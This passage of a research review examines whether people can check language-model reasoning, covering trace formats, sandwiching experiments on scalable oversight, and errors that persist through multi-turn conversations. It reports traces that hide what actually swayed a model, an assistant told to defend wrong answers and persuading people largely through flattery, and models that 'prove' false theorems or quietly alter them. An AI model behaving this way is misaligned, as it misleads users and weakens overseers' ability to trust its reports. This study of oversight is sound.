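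Schröppel recruited 122 people and analysed data from 80, after excluding those who failed attention checks or repeatedly copied text from the page. Participants checked four GSM8K solutions by the model Llama 3.3, two right and two wrong. Those who used the new format gave it higher ratings than the others gave ordinary traces, both for usefulness (5.8 against 5.4 out of 7) and for ease of use (6.1 against 5.7). But they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for people with ordinary traces, which was not a significant difference. At least one of the two wrong solutions was recognised as wrong by 13 of the 37 people with the new format and 24 of the 43 with ordinary traces. That difference could also be chance, but it doesn't suggest that the new format helped.

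One likely reason is length, since the self-contained steps made the traces about three times as long. The errors also differed, because they were Llama's own rather than planted, and came from a problem set where it gets about 95% right. People may well also misread a problem that such a model gets wrong, and if the model has misread the question, every self-contained step can look correct.

### Steps compared with a bare answer

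*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) included a group that did not see the model's steps, which is needed to tell whether the steps help at all. The study used maths, physics and chemistry questions that most participants could not solve, taken from the entrance exam for India's top engineering institutes. The 125 participants had finished high school but had no further training in these subjects. Each judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and lost 25 cents of a bonus for every misjudgement.

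The researchers split the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw R1's full trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation by another model, which the researchers had told to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, in which the same model gave reasons the answer might be correct and reasons it might be incorrect.

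Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers, both right and wrong, and that only the two-sided explanation improves discrimination. Their data support only part of this conclusion. The table gives each group's acceptance rates and the d′ (discrimination) and c (reluctance to reject) values calculated from them.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
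|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

People who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but they caught practically the same share of wrong ones, 46%. They were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, about as good as people who read the two-sided explanation, but they were also more reluctant to reject answers, so they caught no more errors. The two-sided explanation helped people tell right from wrong answers without making them more reluctant to reject, and they caught 53% of the errors. The one-sided explanation comes closest to the paper's conclusion, since people who read it caught the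 fewest errors, 42%.

All of these differences are uncertain. Each group had 25 people, so the 95% confidence interval for its share of wrong answers accepted is about 20 points wide. The researchers compared each format with the two-sided explanation, but did not compare full traces with the answer alone. People who saw the two-sided explanation judged more accurately than those who saw only the answer (p = 0.03), and accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw the one-sided explanation (p = 0.02). Neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. Full traces and two-sided explanations did not differ significantly in accuracy or in wrong answers accepted.

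One exam problem shows how a two-sided explanation might help. The task was to integrate *x*² cos *x* / (1 + *eˣ*) from −π/2 to π/2, and R1 correctly answered π²/4 − 2. The case against this answer was that a solver might misapply the symmetry of the integrand, forget a factor of one half or get a sign wrong when integrating by parts. R1 had made none of these mistakes, but the list shows a reader which steps to check, and a one-sided explanation does not. One model wrote both sides, whereas in a debate each side has its own advocate.

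*Explaining Too Much?*, by Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), is a larger experiment with a less encouraging result. In it, 559 people answered ten logic questions in the style of the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from a chatbot that got five of the ten right. People who saw a summary of the chatbot's reasoning along with its answers trusted it more than people who saw only the answers (3.83 versus 3.61 on a five-point scale), but they did no better on the questions (6.11 versus 6.18 on average).

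A third group saw full traces and scored only 5.46. These traces came from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model, because the other two groups used GPT-5, whose full traces are not available. The researchers picked questions on which both models scored the same, but the models may still have differed in style and in the kinds of mistakes they made. The drop may therefore have little to do with the length of the traces, although some participants complained about it, and one called the responses "so incredibly long".

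All three groups believed they had answered about eight questions correctly. Most people did not use the steps to test the answer. Asked how they had used the chatbot, 35% of those with full traces said it was their main source of answers, and only 21% said they had worked out their own answer and compared it with the trace. With summaries, the shares were 28% and 29%.

Because overall scores do not reveal how many errors people caught, summaries could have changed that number without changing the average.

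### Tone, contradictions and sources

The tone of a trace can also influence readers. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to yes-or-no factual questions, each followed by the model's reasoning. Some of the reasoning ended with a sentence expressing confidence, some with a hesitant sentence, and some with neither. People accepted 96% of the answers with the confident ending, 91% with neither and 84% with the hesitant one. Tone changed how readily people accepted an answer, but it could not have helped them tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning, because the researchers added the same kinds of sentences to both.

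The same experiment tested whether people notice flawed reasoning. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The correct answer, no, came with either sound reasoning, which was that Miami is in Florida, or flawed reasoning, which was that Miami is in California but on the Atlantic. Across all the questions, people accepted the answer 94% of the time when the reasoning was sound and 86% of the time when it was flawed.

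The 86% doesn't necessarily mean that people failed to notice errors, because anyone who knows where Miami is should accept the answer however bad the reasoning is. If the other questions worked in the same way, the experiment shows that flawed steps make people somewhat warier, but not how often they would accept a wrong answer. Whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only when the reader clicked a button made no significant difference.

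The material that accompanies an explanation may matter more than how the explanation appears on the screen. In an experiment cited by Palod and colleagues, Sunnie Kim and colleagues studied how 308 people relied on a language model's answers. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made them rely less on the wrong ones, as did inconsistencies within an explanation. Both give readers something to compare, either a claim and its source or two inconsistent statements. Irons and colleagues found much the same when they replaced an explanation with passages from the original article.

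### Why a trace may not describe the computation

People read traces to check whether the argument is sound and to learn how the model got its answer. Traces serve the second purpose only if they are faithful, meaning that they describe the computation that produced the answer.

A model's written steps are not guaranteed to show how it reached its answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a large calculation inside the network determines each token. The text shows only the results of these calculations. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, which encourages steps that lead to correct answers, whether or not they describe what happened inside the network. Writing out steps does tend to improve a model's answers, because the model can build on what it has already written, but the steps can help in this way without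 accurately explaining why the model chose its answer.

Researchers can test faithfulness by adding a hint about the answer to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the trace never mentions it, the trace is not a faithful account of how the model reached that answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues used this method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it. Palod and colleagues cite that paper along with work by Karthik Valmeekam and others, who found that a model can reach a correct answer even when its trace doesn't make sense to a reader. They also report that the correctness of a trace is only loosely related to the correctness of the answer.

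In their commercial products, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have mostly shown users a summary instead of the trace itself. A summary can leave out what a reader would need to check. For the integral above, the summary shown to participants gives the final value "after performing the necessary calculations", which skips the whole integration by parts.

Readers are poor at telling a faithful account from a plausible one. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes for 57% of the full traces and 83% of the one-sided explanations. A different model had written those explanations from only the question and the answer, so they could not have described how R1 reached its answers.

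People's feeling that they had understood was also a poor guide to whether an answer was right. When they rated a full trace helpful, they had accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they rated it unhelpful. They rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to believe the answer.

An unfaithful trace can still be worth checking. If the steps form a complete argument, the argument proves its conclusion however the model found it. A student who verifies every line of a derivation can rely on the result even if the model had simply remembered the answer and worked backwards. Faithfulness matters much more when a step reports a judgement that the reader cannot repeat. Suppose a model reviewing a medical case writes that the symptoms favour one diagnosis, when what actually swayed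 it was a remark by the doctor. The sentence may look perfectly reasonable, and reading it more carefully will not bring the real reason to light. (An agent's action log is different, since ordinary software can record what the agent did regardless of what the model wrote.)

A trace can also contain a flaw when the answer is right, as the Miami example shows. A reader who finds a bad step therefore has good reason to look further, but not always to reject the answer.

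### Whether the reader can check the steps

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) offers a reason why results on AI explanations are so mixed. As Lim and colleagues summarise it, explanations help only when people can verify the answer. Applied to traces, this means a step helps when the reader can check it against something they know or can look up, and otherwise only makes the answer sound more convincing.

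The integral contains steps of both kinds. R1's solution relies on the fact that 1/(1 + *eˣ*) and 1/(1 + *e*⁻*ˣ*) add up to 1. A reader who has never seen this can try it on a calculator with *x* = 1, which gives 0.269 + 0.731. The solution then integrates *x*² cos *x* by parts. Someone who never learned the method can see little more than that the lines look like competent mathematics.

Several results fit the idea that steps help readers who have the means to check them. Undergraduates, who can do grade-school arithmetic, located more faulty steps when interactive formats put the necessary numbers beside each step than readers of ordinary text did. Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, and false acceptance was highest with one-sided explanations of exam problems, which offered no independent check. The LSAT results fit less well, because summaries brought no improvement even though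 each question contains everything needed to check its answer.

Schröppel's experiment is harder to reconcile with the criterion. It used the same kind of school maths as the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, and Schröppel had designed the steps to be checked, but accuracy did not improve. The six styles of reasoning are also a problem for the criterion. The arithmetic was equally hard to check in every style, yet people located 95.5% of the faulty steps with plain reasoning and 57.1% with a plan and solution.

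Effort may account for some of this. Lim and colleagues cite work by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showing that people verify only when it takes little enough effort. Someone able to check a step may still not bother if the trace is three times as long, or if they have to compare a plan with its execution. But Fernandes and colleagues found no significant difference in reported workload between people given full traces, summaries or answers alone, so readers may avoid the effort by skimming.

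The results from the exam problems are the hardest to reconcile with the criterion. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. Traces misled those who said they knew and helped those who said they didn't, which is the opposite of what the simplest version of the criterion predicts.

| Could the person solve the problem? | Accuracy with the answer only | Accuracy with the full trace |
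|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer immediately | 80.0% | 63.6% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.7% |
| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% |

People who knew the answer had little use for steps, because they could compare their own answer with R1's directly. Few people were in that position, so the first row may be partly chance. One explanation for the bottom row is that checking a step takes less knowledge than solving the problem. For example, a person who would never have thought of the symmetry trick can still confirm it on a calculator. If so, failing to solve a problem is a poor measure of being unable to check it, and the result does not count against the criterion.

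Another explanation is that readers noticed signs of trouble without verifying anything. R1's full traces contain second thoughts and changes of direction, and a muddled trace may have made people doubt answers that were wrong. That would explain why people judged more accurately when they found the trace unhelpful, and why they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the full trace than with its tidier summary. But such signs are unreliable, since R1's correct solution to the integral also includes the question "But wait: is that property always valid?" before confirming that it is.

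These experiments can't distinguish between the explanations because they differ in their problems, readers and displays. Fernandes and colleagues propose a more direct test that keeps the task the same and varies only whether readers can check the answer with one click, such as with a calculator or a search. If the criterion is right, traces should help readers tell right answers from wrong ones when they have this check, and should only make them more willing to accept the answer when they don't.

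## Questioning the model step by step

A reader who can't check a step can still ask the model about it. The student with the ten-step derivation could ask why swapping the integrals is valid, then open a new chat and ask for the general condition without mentioning the derivation. If the two replies conflict, at least one is wrong, and the student can tell this without knowing the condition. Several experiments have tested how well such questioning works for people who know less about a subject than the model does.

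### The sandwiching design

An experiment of this kind needs someone who knows the right answers but doesn't help find them. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which the model's ability falls between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts can neither do the task reliably nor judge the model's work unaided, while the experts can do both. The non-experts supervise the model using whatever method the researchers want to test, without help from the experts or from anything the experts have written. The experts only judge the result at the end.

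Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model is trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, but also on outdated research and uninformed social media posts. Non-experts have to get sound advice from it without consulting a clinician or a medical textbook. Clinicians then grade the advice.

The non-experts represent everyone in a future where no person can check the model's work directly. If a method works for them on the first attempt, before any expert corrects them, it might also work in that future. Sandwiching therefore tests methods for scalable oversight, in which weaker judges supervise a more capable model. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses this design, with non-experts guiding a model as it writes software requirements.

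### The first experiment

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first sandwiching experiment in a simplified form. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they didn't need experts to mark the results. One set came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level, and the other from QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words. These stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes.

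Five people worked on each set, answering 100 questions with help from an Anthropic chatbot and another 100 alone. They could question the chatbot however they liked. The results exclude one person from each group who did better alone than the model.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
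| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best score, and much higher than people working alone. The participants attributed this partly to cross-examining the model. They asked for facts and definitions before an answer, so that a wrong answer would not affect what came later. They also asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question and asked the model to show its steps. They often reset the chat between questions because the model tended not to contradict what it had already written there.

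One exam question asked for the legal name of a deed clause restricting lots to a minimum size. The participant first asked the chatbot an open question without giving the options. After a reset, they asked it to define several of the options and choose the one that fitted. After another reset, they pasted in the whole question. The first approach produced a description compatible with the correct answer, "negative covenant", and the other two produced the answer itself.

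Participants could check answers to the story questions more directly. They asked for a quote that contained the answer and then searched the story for it. They hardly ever reset the chat.

Bowman and colleagues presented the result as encouraging, but not as proof that the method was safe to use. Participants learned the correct answer after each question, which someone supervising a model on an unsolved problem couldn't do. This probably made little difference to the scores, since accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work. Participants also sometimes accepted plausible false claims. On exam questions where the group's pooled vote gave an answer 99% confidence, that answer was right only 81% of the time.

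### A simpler explanation for the gain

Recchia and colleagues suspected that participants had gained less from cross-examining the model than from accepting its answers when they didn't know their own. Each exam question had four options, so a person who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 57%, which is what the participants scored without the model. If this person instead takes the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, they score 76%. With the model, the participants scored 75%.

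That calculation favors the explanation, because it assumes that people know exactly which answers they know and that the model does as well on the questions they don't know as on the others. But it shows that participants could have achieved the exam result without catching the model in an error. For the story questions, the same calculation gives 72%, five points below the actual score, so participants may have contributed more there, such as by looking up the quotes.

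Recchia and colleagues then reanalysed the conversations, along with a second dataset from the same team. The table gives the average number of messages people sent before answering.

| Conversations | Messages before a right answer | Messages before a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, original data | 4.52 | 5.60 |
| Exam questions, second set | 3.61 | 5.80 |
| Story questions, original data | 4.53 | 4.54 |
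| Story questions, second set | 4.35 | 4.59 |

In both sets of data, people who sent more than one message were significantly less likely to get the exam questions right. So were people who reset the chat, which was supposed to be one of the more useful techniques. On the story questions, the length of the conversation made no significant difference.

This correlation could arise because people talk longer when a question is harder and also get more of the hard questions wrong. Questioning the model could then help on every question and still be associated with more errors overall, just as people who see doctors more often tend to be in worse health. A similar pattern would appear if people deferred to the model when in doubt, since someone who knows the answer has little reason to talk to it.

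The original data could help to separate these readings. Every participant answered every question, so one could compare long and short conversations about the same question. The published reanalysis pools the questions instead. Even a comparison within each question would have a problem, because the people who know least about a question may also send the most messages. Only an experiment that randomly assigned the number of messages would settle which reading is right.

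Harder questions don't always lead to longer conversations, either. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) found in pilot tests for *ChatBench* that people given college-level maths questions tended to accept the chatbot's first answer without much discussion. Those people were crowd workers, though, and may have been less persistent than the participants in the 2022 experiment, who sent the researchers pages of notes. Long conversations may also make the model less accurate, as Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* when they presented the possible answers to clinical questions one after another.

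The reanalysis therefore removes much of the reason to think that cross-examination produced the gain on exam questions, but it doesn't show that cross-examination does harm.

### Conversations about questions people couldn't answer

For their first study, Recchia and colleagues chose questions on subjects that people would know little about. Each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions: one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Working alone, they got 55% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

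Participants then discussed each question with GPT-3.5. (One passage of the paper names GPT-4, but the description of the method and the results point to GPT-3.5.) The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew that it was usually but not always right. A tutorial taught them the cross-examination techniques from the 2022 experiment and tested them on the main points. They typically spent about seven minutes on a question.

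After the conversations, participants were right 71% of the time, significantly less than the model's 75%. But they moved further towards the model's original answer when it was right than when it was wrong. With the average shift, someone who started with 50% confidence in the model's answer would end at about 82% if it was right and 69% if it was wrong.

Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer to it, an error detection rate of 38%. Participants also ended up with the wrong answer to roughly 100 of the 576 questions that the model had got right. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.6, so participants could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. But the model gave three right answers for every wrong one, and rejecting its answers lost participants more right answers than it gained them.

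Recchia and colleagues read through the 72 conversations to see how people had escaped the model's error.

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The person found a contradiction, worked out the answer from information they drew out, or both | 40 |
| The model supported the right answer this time and never clearly went back on it | 20 |
| The person learned nothing useful | 6 |
| The person apparently chose the opposite of what they meant | 4 |
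| The person used an outside source | 1 |
| The person already knew the answer | 1 |

By this count, questioning exposed an error in 40 of 192 cases, or 21%. Even that may be a little high, because a contradiction gives a person reason to distrust the model but doesn't show which option is right. With two options, a person who then guesses will be right half the time.

The 20 conversations in the second row show another way talking can help. A model that answers a question wrongly may answer it correctly when a person rewords it, or simply on another attempt. In a further test that hints at this effect, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 one of each participant's conversations and told it to imitate that person's strategy on new questions. Most participants' strategies made little difference, but the strategy of one person who had especially long conversations raised the model's score from 75%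 to 84.9%. Recchia and colleagues think the long exchanges gave the model more room to work through the problem, much as writing out its reasoning does. If so, the person's questions improved the answer without making the person better at judging it.

Half of the participants had read two arguments by the model before the conversation, one for each option. They moved less towards the model's original answer. The average shift would take someone who started at 50% confidence in that answer to about 74%, compared with 83% among participants who hadn't read the arguments. Those who had read them were also right more often on the questions the model had got wrong (p < 0.001), and were not clearly less accurate on the rest.

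This is the most promising result in the study, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. People who read the arguments scored 73%, against 69% for those who did not. However, their stated probabilities were further from the truth on average, because those who did not read them were more confident in a model that was usually right. Reading the two arguments resembles judging a one-round debate, except that participants could question the model afterwards.

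### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in the first study could not look anything up. In the second, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers web access and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. For each one, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer and reasoning but could not talk to the model. GPT-4 had chosen each answer itself, a set-up known as open consultancy, and was right 75% of the time.

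Half of the participants also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the list did significantly worse, at 72% against 74%. In the second wave, which paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer, they scored 75% against 74%.

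One question, about choosing the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", shows why such a list might not help. The two options differed in a single word. GPT-4 rightly suggested looking up both versions of that word, but it also suggested checking the phrase for "At the funeral, I" and the construction for "can only", which were identical in both options. Confirming these would make GPT-4's explanation look more reliable without helping to show which option was better.

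Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to help a non-expert. When GPT-4 was wrong, the list usually included at least one useful suggestion, but the participant had to recognise which one it was.

The list also didn't make people more sceptical of GPT-4's wrong answers. Both groups moved equally far towards those, but people with the list moved less towards its right answers, so they were a little worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

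Doing research made people in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and a person who looks them up will find support for most of them. Each confirmed statement may seem to support the conclusion. The bonus did not prevent this, which suggests that more effort alone does not solve the problem.

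A separate group of ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly everyone in that group.

The scores of people who saw only GPT-4's answer had a standard deviation of 4 points, compared with 12 for people without AI. If each person made 48 independent judgements with a 74% chance of being right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points. One would expect scores as close together as these if most people gave the same answers as GPT-4. Seeing its answer may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones. Ten people are too few to establish that, and they were recruited separately instead of being assigned at random.

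### When the model repeats its errors

One of the main ways people caught errors in the first study was by finding contradictions, but this works only if the model contradicts itself more often when it is wrong. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and, after a reset, repeats a right answer 95% of the time. A person asks twice and gets the same answer both times.

| How often the model repeats a wrong answer | Chance that the repeated answer is right | Errors that asking twice exposes |
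|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 50% |
| 90% | 76% | 10% |
| 95% | 75% | 5% |

In the last row, the model repeats wrong answers as often as right ones, so the second question doesn't help the person judge whether the answer is right. The person may still feel reassured because the model repeated its answer.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error self-consistent if a model gave the same wrong answer in 15 further attempts. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. A standard automatic method that checks for disagreement between attempts detected the varying errors well but did no better than chance on the self-consistent ones.

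Training models to reason before they answer may add to the problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of the model Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off, without otherwise changing the model. On five sets of problems, two wrong answers to the same problem were always more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger version, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49% on maths problems and from 61% to 74% on graduate-level science questions. Reasoning also reduced errors, but asking again would expose a smaller share of those that remained.

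Tests of other systems found the same kind of error. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave confidently wrong answers on 28% of the graduate-level science cases no matter who ran the test, although a few of those questions may have had faulty answer keys. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models took an economics exam. A misleading passage in the question lowered their accuracy from 62% to 49%, but their explanations stayed as coherent and their answers as consistent as before.

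Consistency is still some evidence that a model is right. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that AI agents were more often right on tasks where they behaved the same way each time. On the hardest tasks, where a person is most likely to need the check, the relationship mostly reversed. Of 61 cases in which an agent was consistent, 52 were marked wrong, and around 70% of those were genuine errors. Models also still contradict themselves. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) includes a question about being disconnected on which Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every attempt, though the researchers picked it as an extreme case.

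Most of these tests repeat the same question, which is a crude form of cross-examination. A person can also ask about something the answer depends on. A model that always makes the same mistake in a derivation might still state the relevant theorem correctly in a new chat, and the student could then see the conflict. Recchia and colleagues warn that even this would probably fail if the model's mistaken beliefs were consistent with each other, or if it was competently deceiving the person.

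Asking a different model may work better. Tan and colleagues found that when one Qwen model made a self-consistent error, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. When the models disagree, the person still has to decide which one is right.

### Experiments with newer models

The chatbots in the sandwiching and confirmation bias experiments date from 2022 and 2023, and later models know much more. If people did well in 2022 because they knew things the model did not, that advantage should shrink as models improve.

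Chang and colleagues found such a change with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, using 396 questions from the same exam collection. On maths, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. Across all the exam subjects and both models in the study, when people answered a question alone and then again with the chatbot, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

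The researchers looked at questions that GPT-4o always got right when it received the full text, but that people got wrong after talking to it. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, so most of the errors did not come from people rejecting its right answers. People had often asked a different or vaguer question, for instance by leaving out a number that the problem needed. Someone who questions a model step by step also decides what information it gets, so they can cause errors as well as catch them.

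In one experiment, people who could check a model's replies still did better than the model alone. Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, gave 112 people nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages. Participants could read the manual, question a chatbot that searched it and showed the passages it had used, or do both. With each of the three model sizes tested, they did better than the chatbot did when it was given each question once. The models were fairly weak, and reading the manual may account for much of the gain. But the result resembles the 2022 result for the story questions, where people could also search the text.

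A later experiment, similar to the conversations with GPT-3.5, was no more encouraging. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the assistant to defend the right answer every time with some participants and the wrong answer every time with others.

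When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they soon adjusted how much they trusted the assistant. One with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21%. Without that feedback, people did not learn to distrust the assistant that was always wrong, even after several conversations. It persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the assistant that was always right, which the researchers treat as no real difference.

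The assistant struggled to defend some wrong answers without becoming incoherent, so people had contradictions to find. Yet it was not generally more persuasive when it argued for the right answer than for a wrong one. It was more persuasive with the right answer only when people were already very confident in their own answer, which suggests that they were relying on what they knew rather than on what their questions had revealed.

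Jones and colleagues also replaced some conversations with a single line that named an answer. People followed this hint much less often than they followed an assistant they could talk to. Flattery was the assistant's tactic most closely associated with success.

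## How a person and a model come to agree on a false step

The assistant in the experiment by Jones and colleagues defended wrong answers because the researchers had told it to. A person and a model can also settle on a wrong answer when neither is trying to persuade the other. Suppose the student with the ten-step derivation is the one who proposes the invalid swap in step four, arguing that the integrand is continuous, which isn't enough over an infinite range. The model agrees and builds steps five to ten on the swap. The steps fit together and end in a neat formula, which the student takes as a sign that step four was right. The swap goes unchecked because the student and the model each rely on the other to check it.

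The same thing can happen if the model invents the step and the student accepts it. Researchers have mostly studied the parts of this loop separately.

### False premises that models accept

In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) tested how often models go along with a false theorem. They had a model alter problems from 2025 maths competitions so that each required a proof of a plausible but false statement. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then refined the wording and discarded problems whose changes were too easy to spot, leaving 504. In one problem, the original task was to prove that a certain kind of polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered task was to prove that it has none.

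GPT-5 did best of the ten models tested, but it still gave "proofs" of 29% of the false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 70%. Most models did worse on problems that were too hard for them. On problems that required a proof, GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false versions when it had solved the original and 47.7% when it hadn't. Users are therefore least likely to get an objection on hard problems, even though they need one most there.

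A model was also more likely to accept a false statement when it seemed to be its own. The researchers asked a model to invent a theorem, replaced its reply with a false statement from their collection, and then asked the model to prove it. Acceptance of false statements rose by up to 15.6 percentage points.

Telling the model to check the problem before solving it helped a lot in some cases, and cut the rate at which DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted false theorems by 34 points. But most of this improvement came from models that proved the correct theorem instead without saying they had changed it. A user who skims such a reply may not notice the change and may go on believing the false theorem.

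*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a newer test, BrokenArXiv, which uses false versions of results from research papers published between February and April 2026. GPT-5.5 resisted 72% of them, GPT-5.4 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16% and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%. The gap between the two OpenAI models suggests that this weakness can shrink quickly. But getting better at maths isn't enough to shrink it, since GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad and still tried to prove most of the false statements.

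BrokenArXiv contains only false statements, so a model that called everything false would get a perfect score. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Euston*, tested a small model on true statements as well. Before they trained it to judge theorems, it rejected 38.0% of the false statements and 38.5% of the true ones, so its objections didn't indicate whether a statement was false. After training, it rejected 79% of the false statements and 51.5% of the true ones. Training made it better at telling them apart, but it would object to a student's correct step about half the time.

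### How an early error carries over

Once a false step is in the conversation, the model has to abandon it to reach the right answer. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested something similar by splitting complete instructions into pieces and revealing at most one piece per message. In one task, the model must work out how long Jay needs to stockpile 60 snowballs if Jay makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. The fact about melting comes last. A model that answers before then will probably say three hours, and must drop that answer to reach the correct one, five hours.

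The 15 models scored 90% on average when they got the whole instruction at once and 65% when they got it in pieces. When they got it in pieces, they tended to guess the missing details, propose a full solution too early and then rely on it. Their best attempts were only slightly worse than with the whole instruction, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task was much wider.

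Another language model played the user in these conversations, and it supplied the missing facts but did not point out mistakes as a tutor would. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models could solve the tasks but misunderstood what the user wanted. A method they based on this idea significantly reduced the loss in performance. If they are right, a clearer correction may be enough to make a model drop a false step.

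Part of the damage comes from the model's own earlier replies. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave models 48 maths problems in pieces. GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of the problems when it saw only the user's messages and 69% when it also saw its own previous replies. Mistral-7B fell from 35% to 6%, but largely for a different reason. When it could see its replies, it tended to keep asking for more information even after it had everything it needed.

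*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether errors in a model's earlier replies, as opposed to the length of those replies, affect its accuracy. The models got a list of words with a number for each, and had to keep a running total as the user named one word at a time. The researchers rewrote the earlier replies so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect after a correct history, but they too got worse as the errors increased. A likely reason is that training teaches models to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of mistakes probably continues with another mistake.

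Qwen3 models that reason before answering were not affected by errors in their earlier answers, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. A model can't ignore its earlier answers in the middle of a derivation, where step five has to start from step four.

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore comes closer to the student's case. The researchers gave 11 reasoning models a problem with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check these before writing their own. On hard problems from a 2024 competition, a single wrong solution cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18%. The strongest models were hardly affected, with GPT-5 going from 89% to 88% and Gemini 3 Pro staying at 99%, but the researchers tested them only on competition maths.

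Telling the weaker models outright that the solution was wrong did not fix the problem. In a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24, their new attempts were still structured like the wrong one. A student who writes "step four is wrong, try again" leaves the old step four in the conversation, where it can keep influencing the model.

A user's mistake can have a similar effect. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares how often models solved spatial reasoning problems with and without a user's error in the conversation. For GPT-4.1 the two rates were only weakly correlated (0.22), so the model could fail a problem after a user's error even if it reliably solved that problem on its own. The correlation was stronger for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.74).

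### Why the later steps look right

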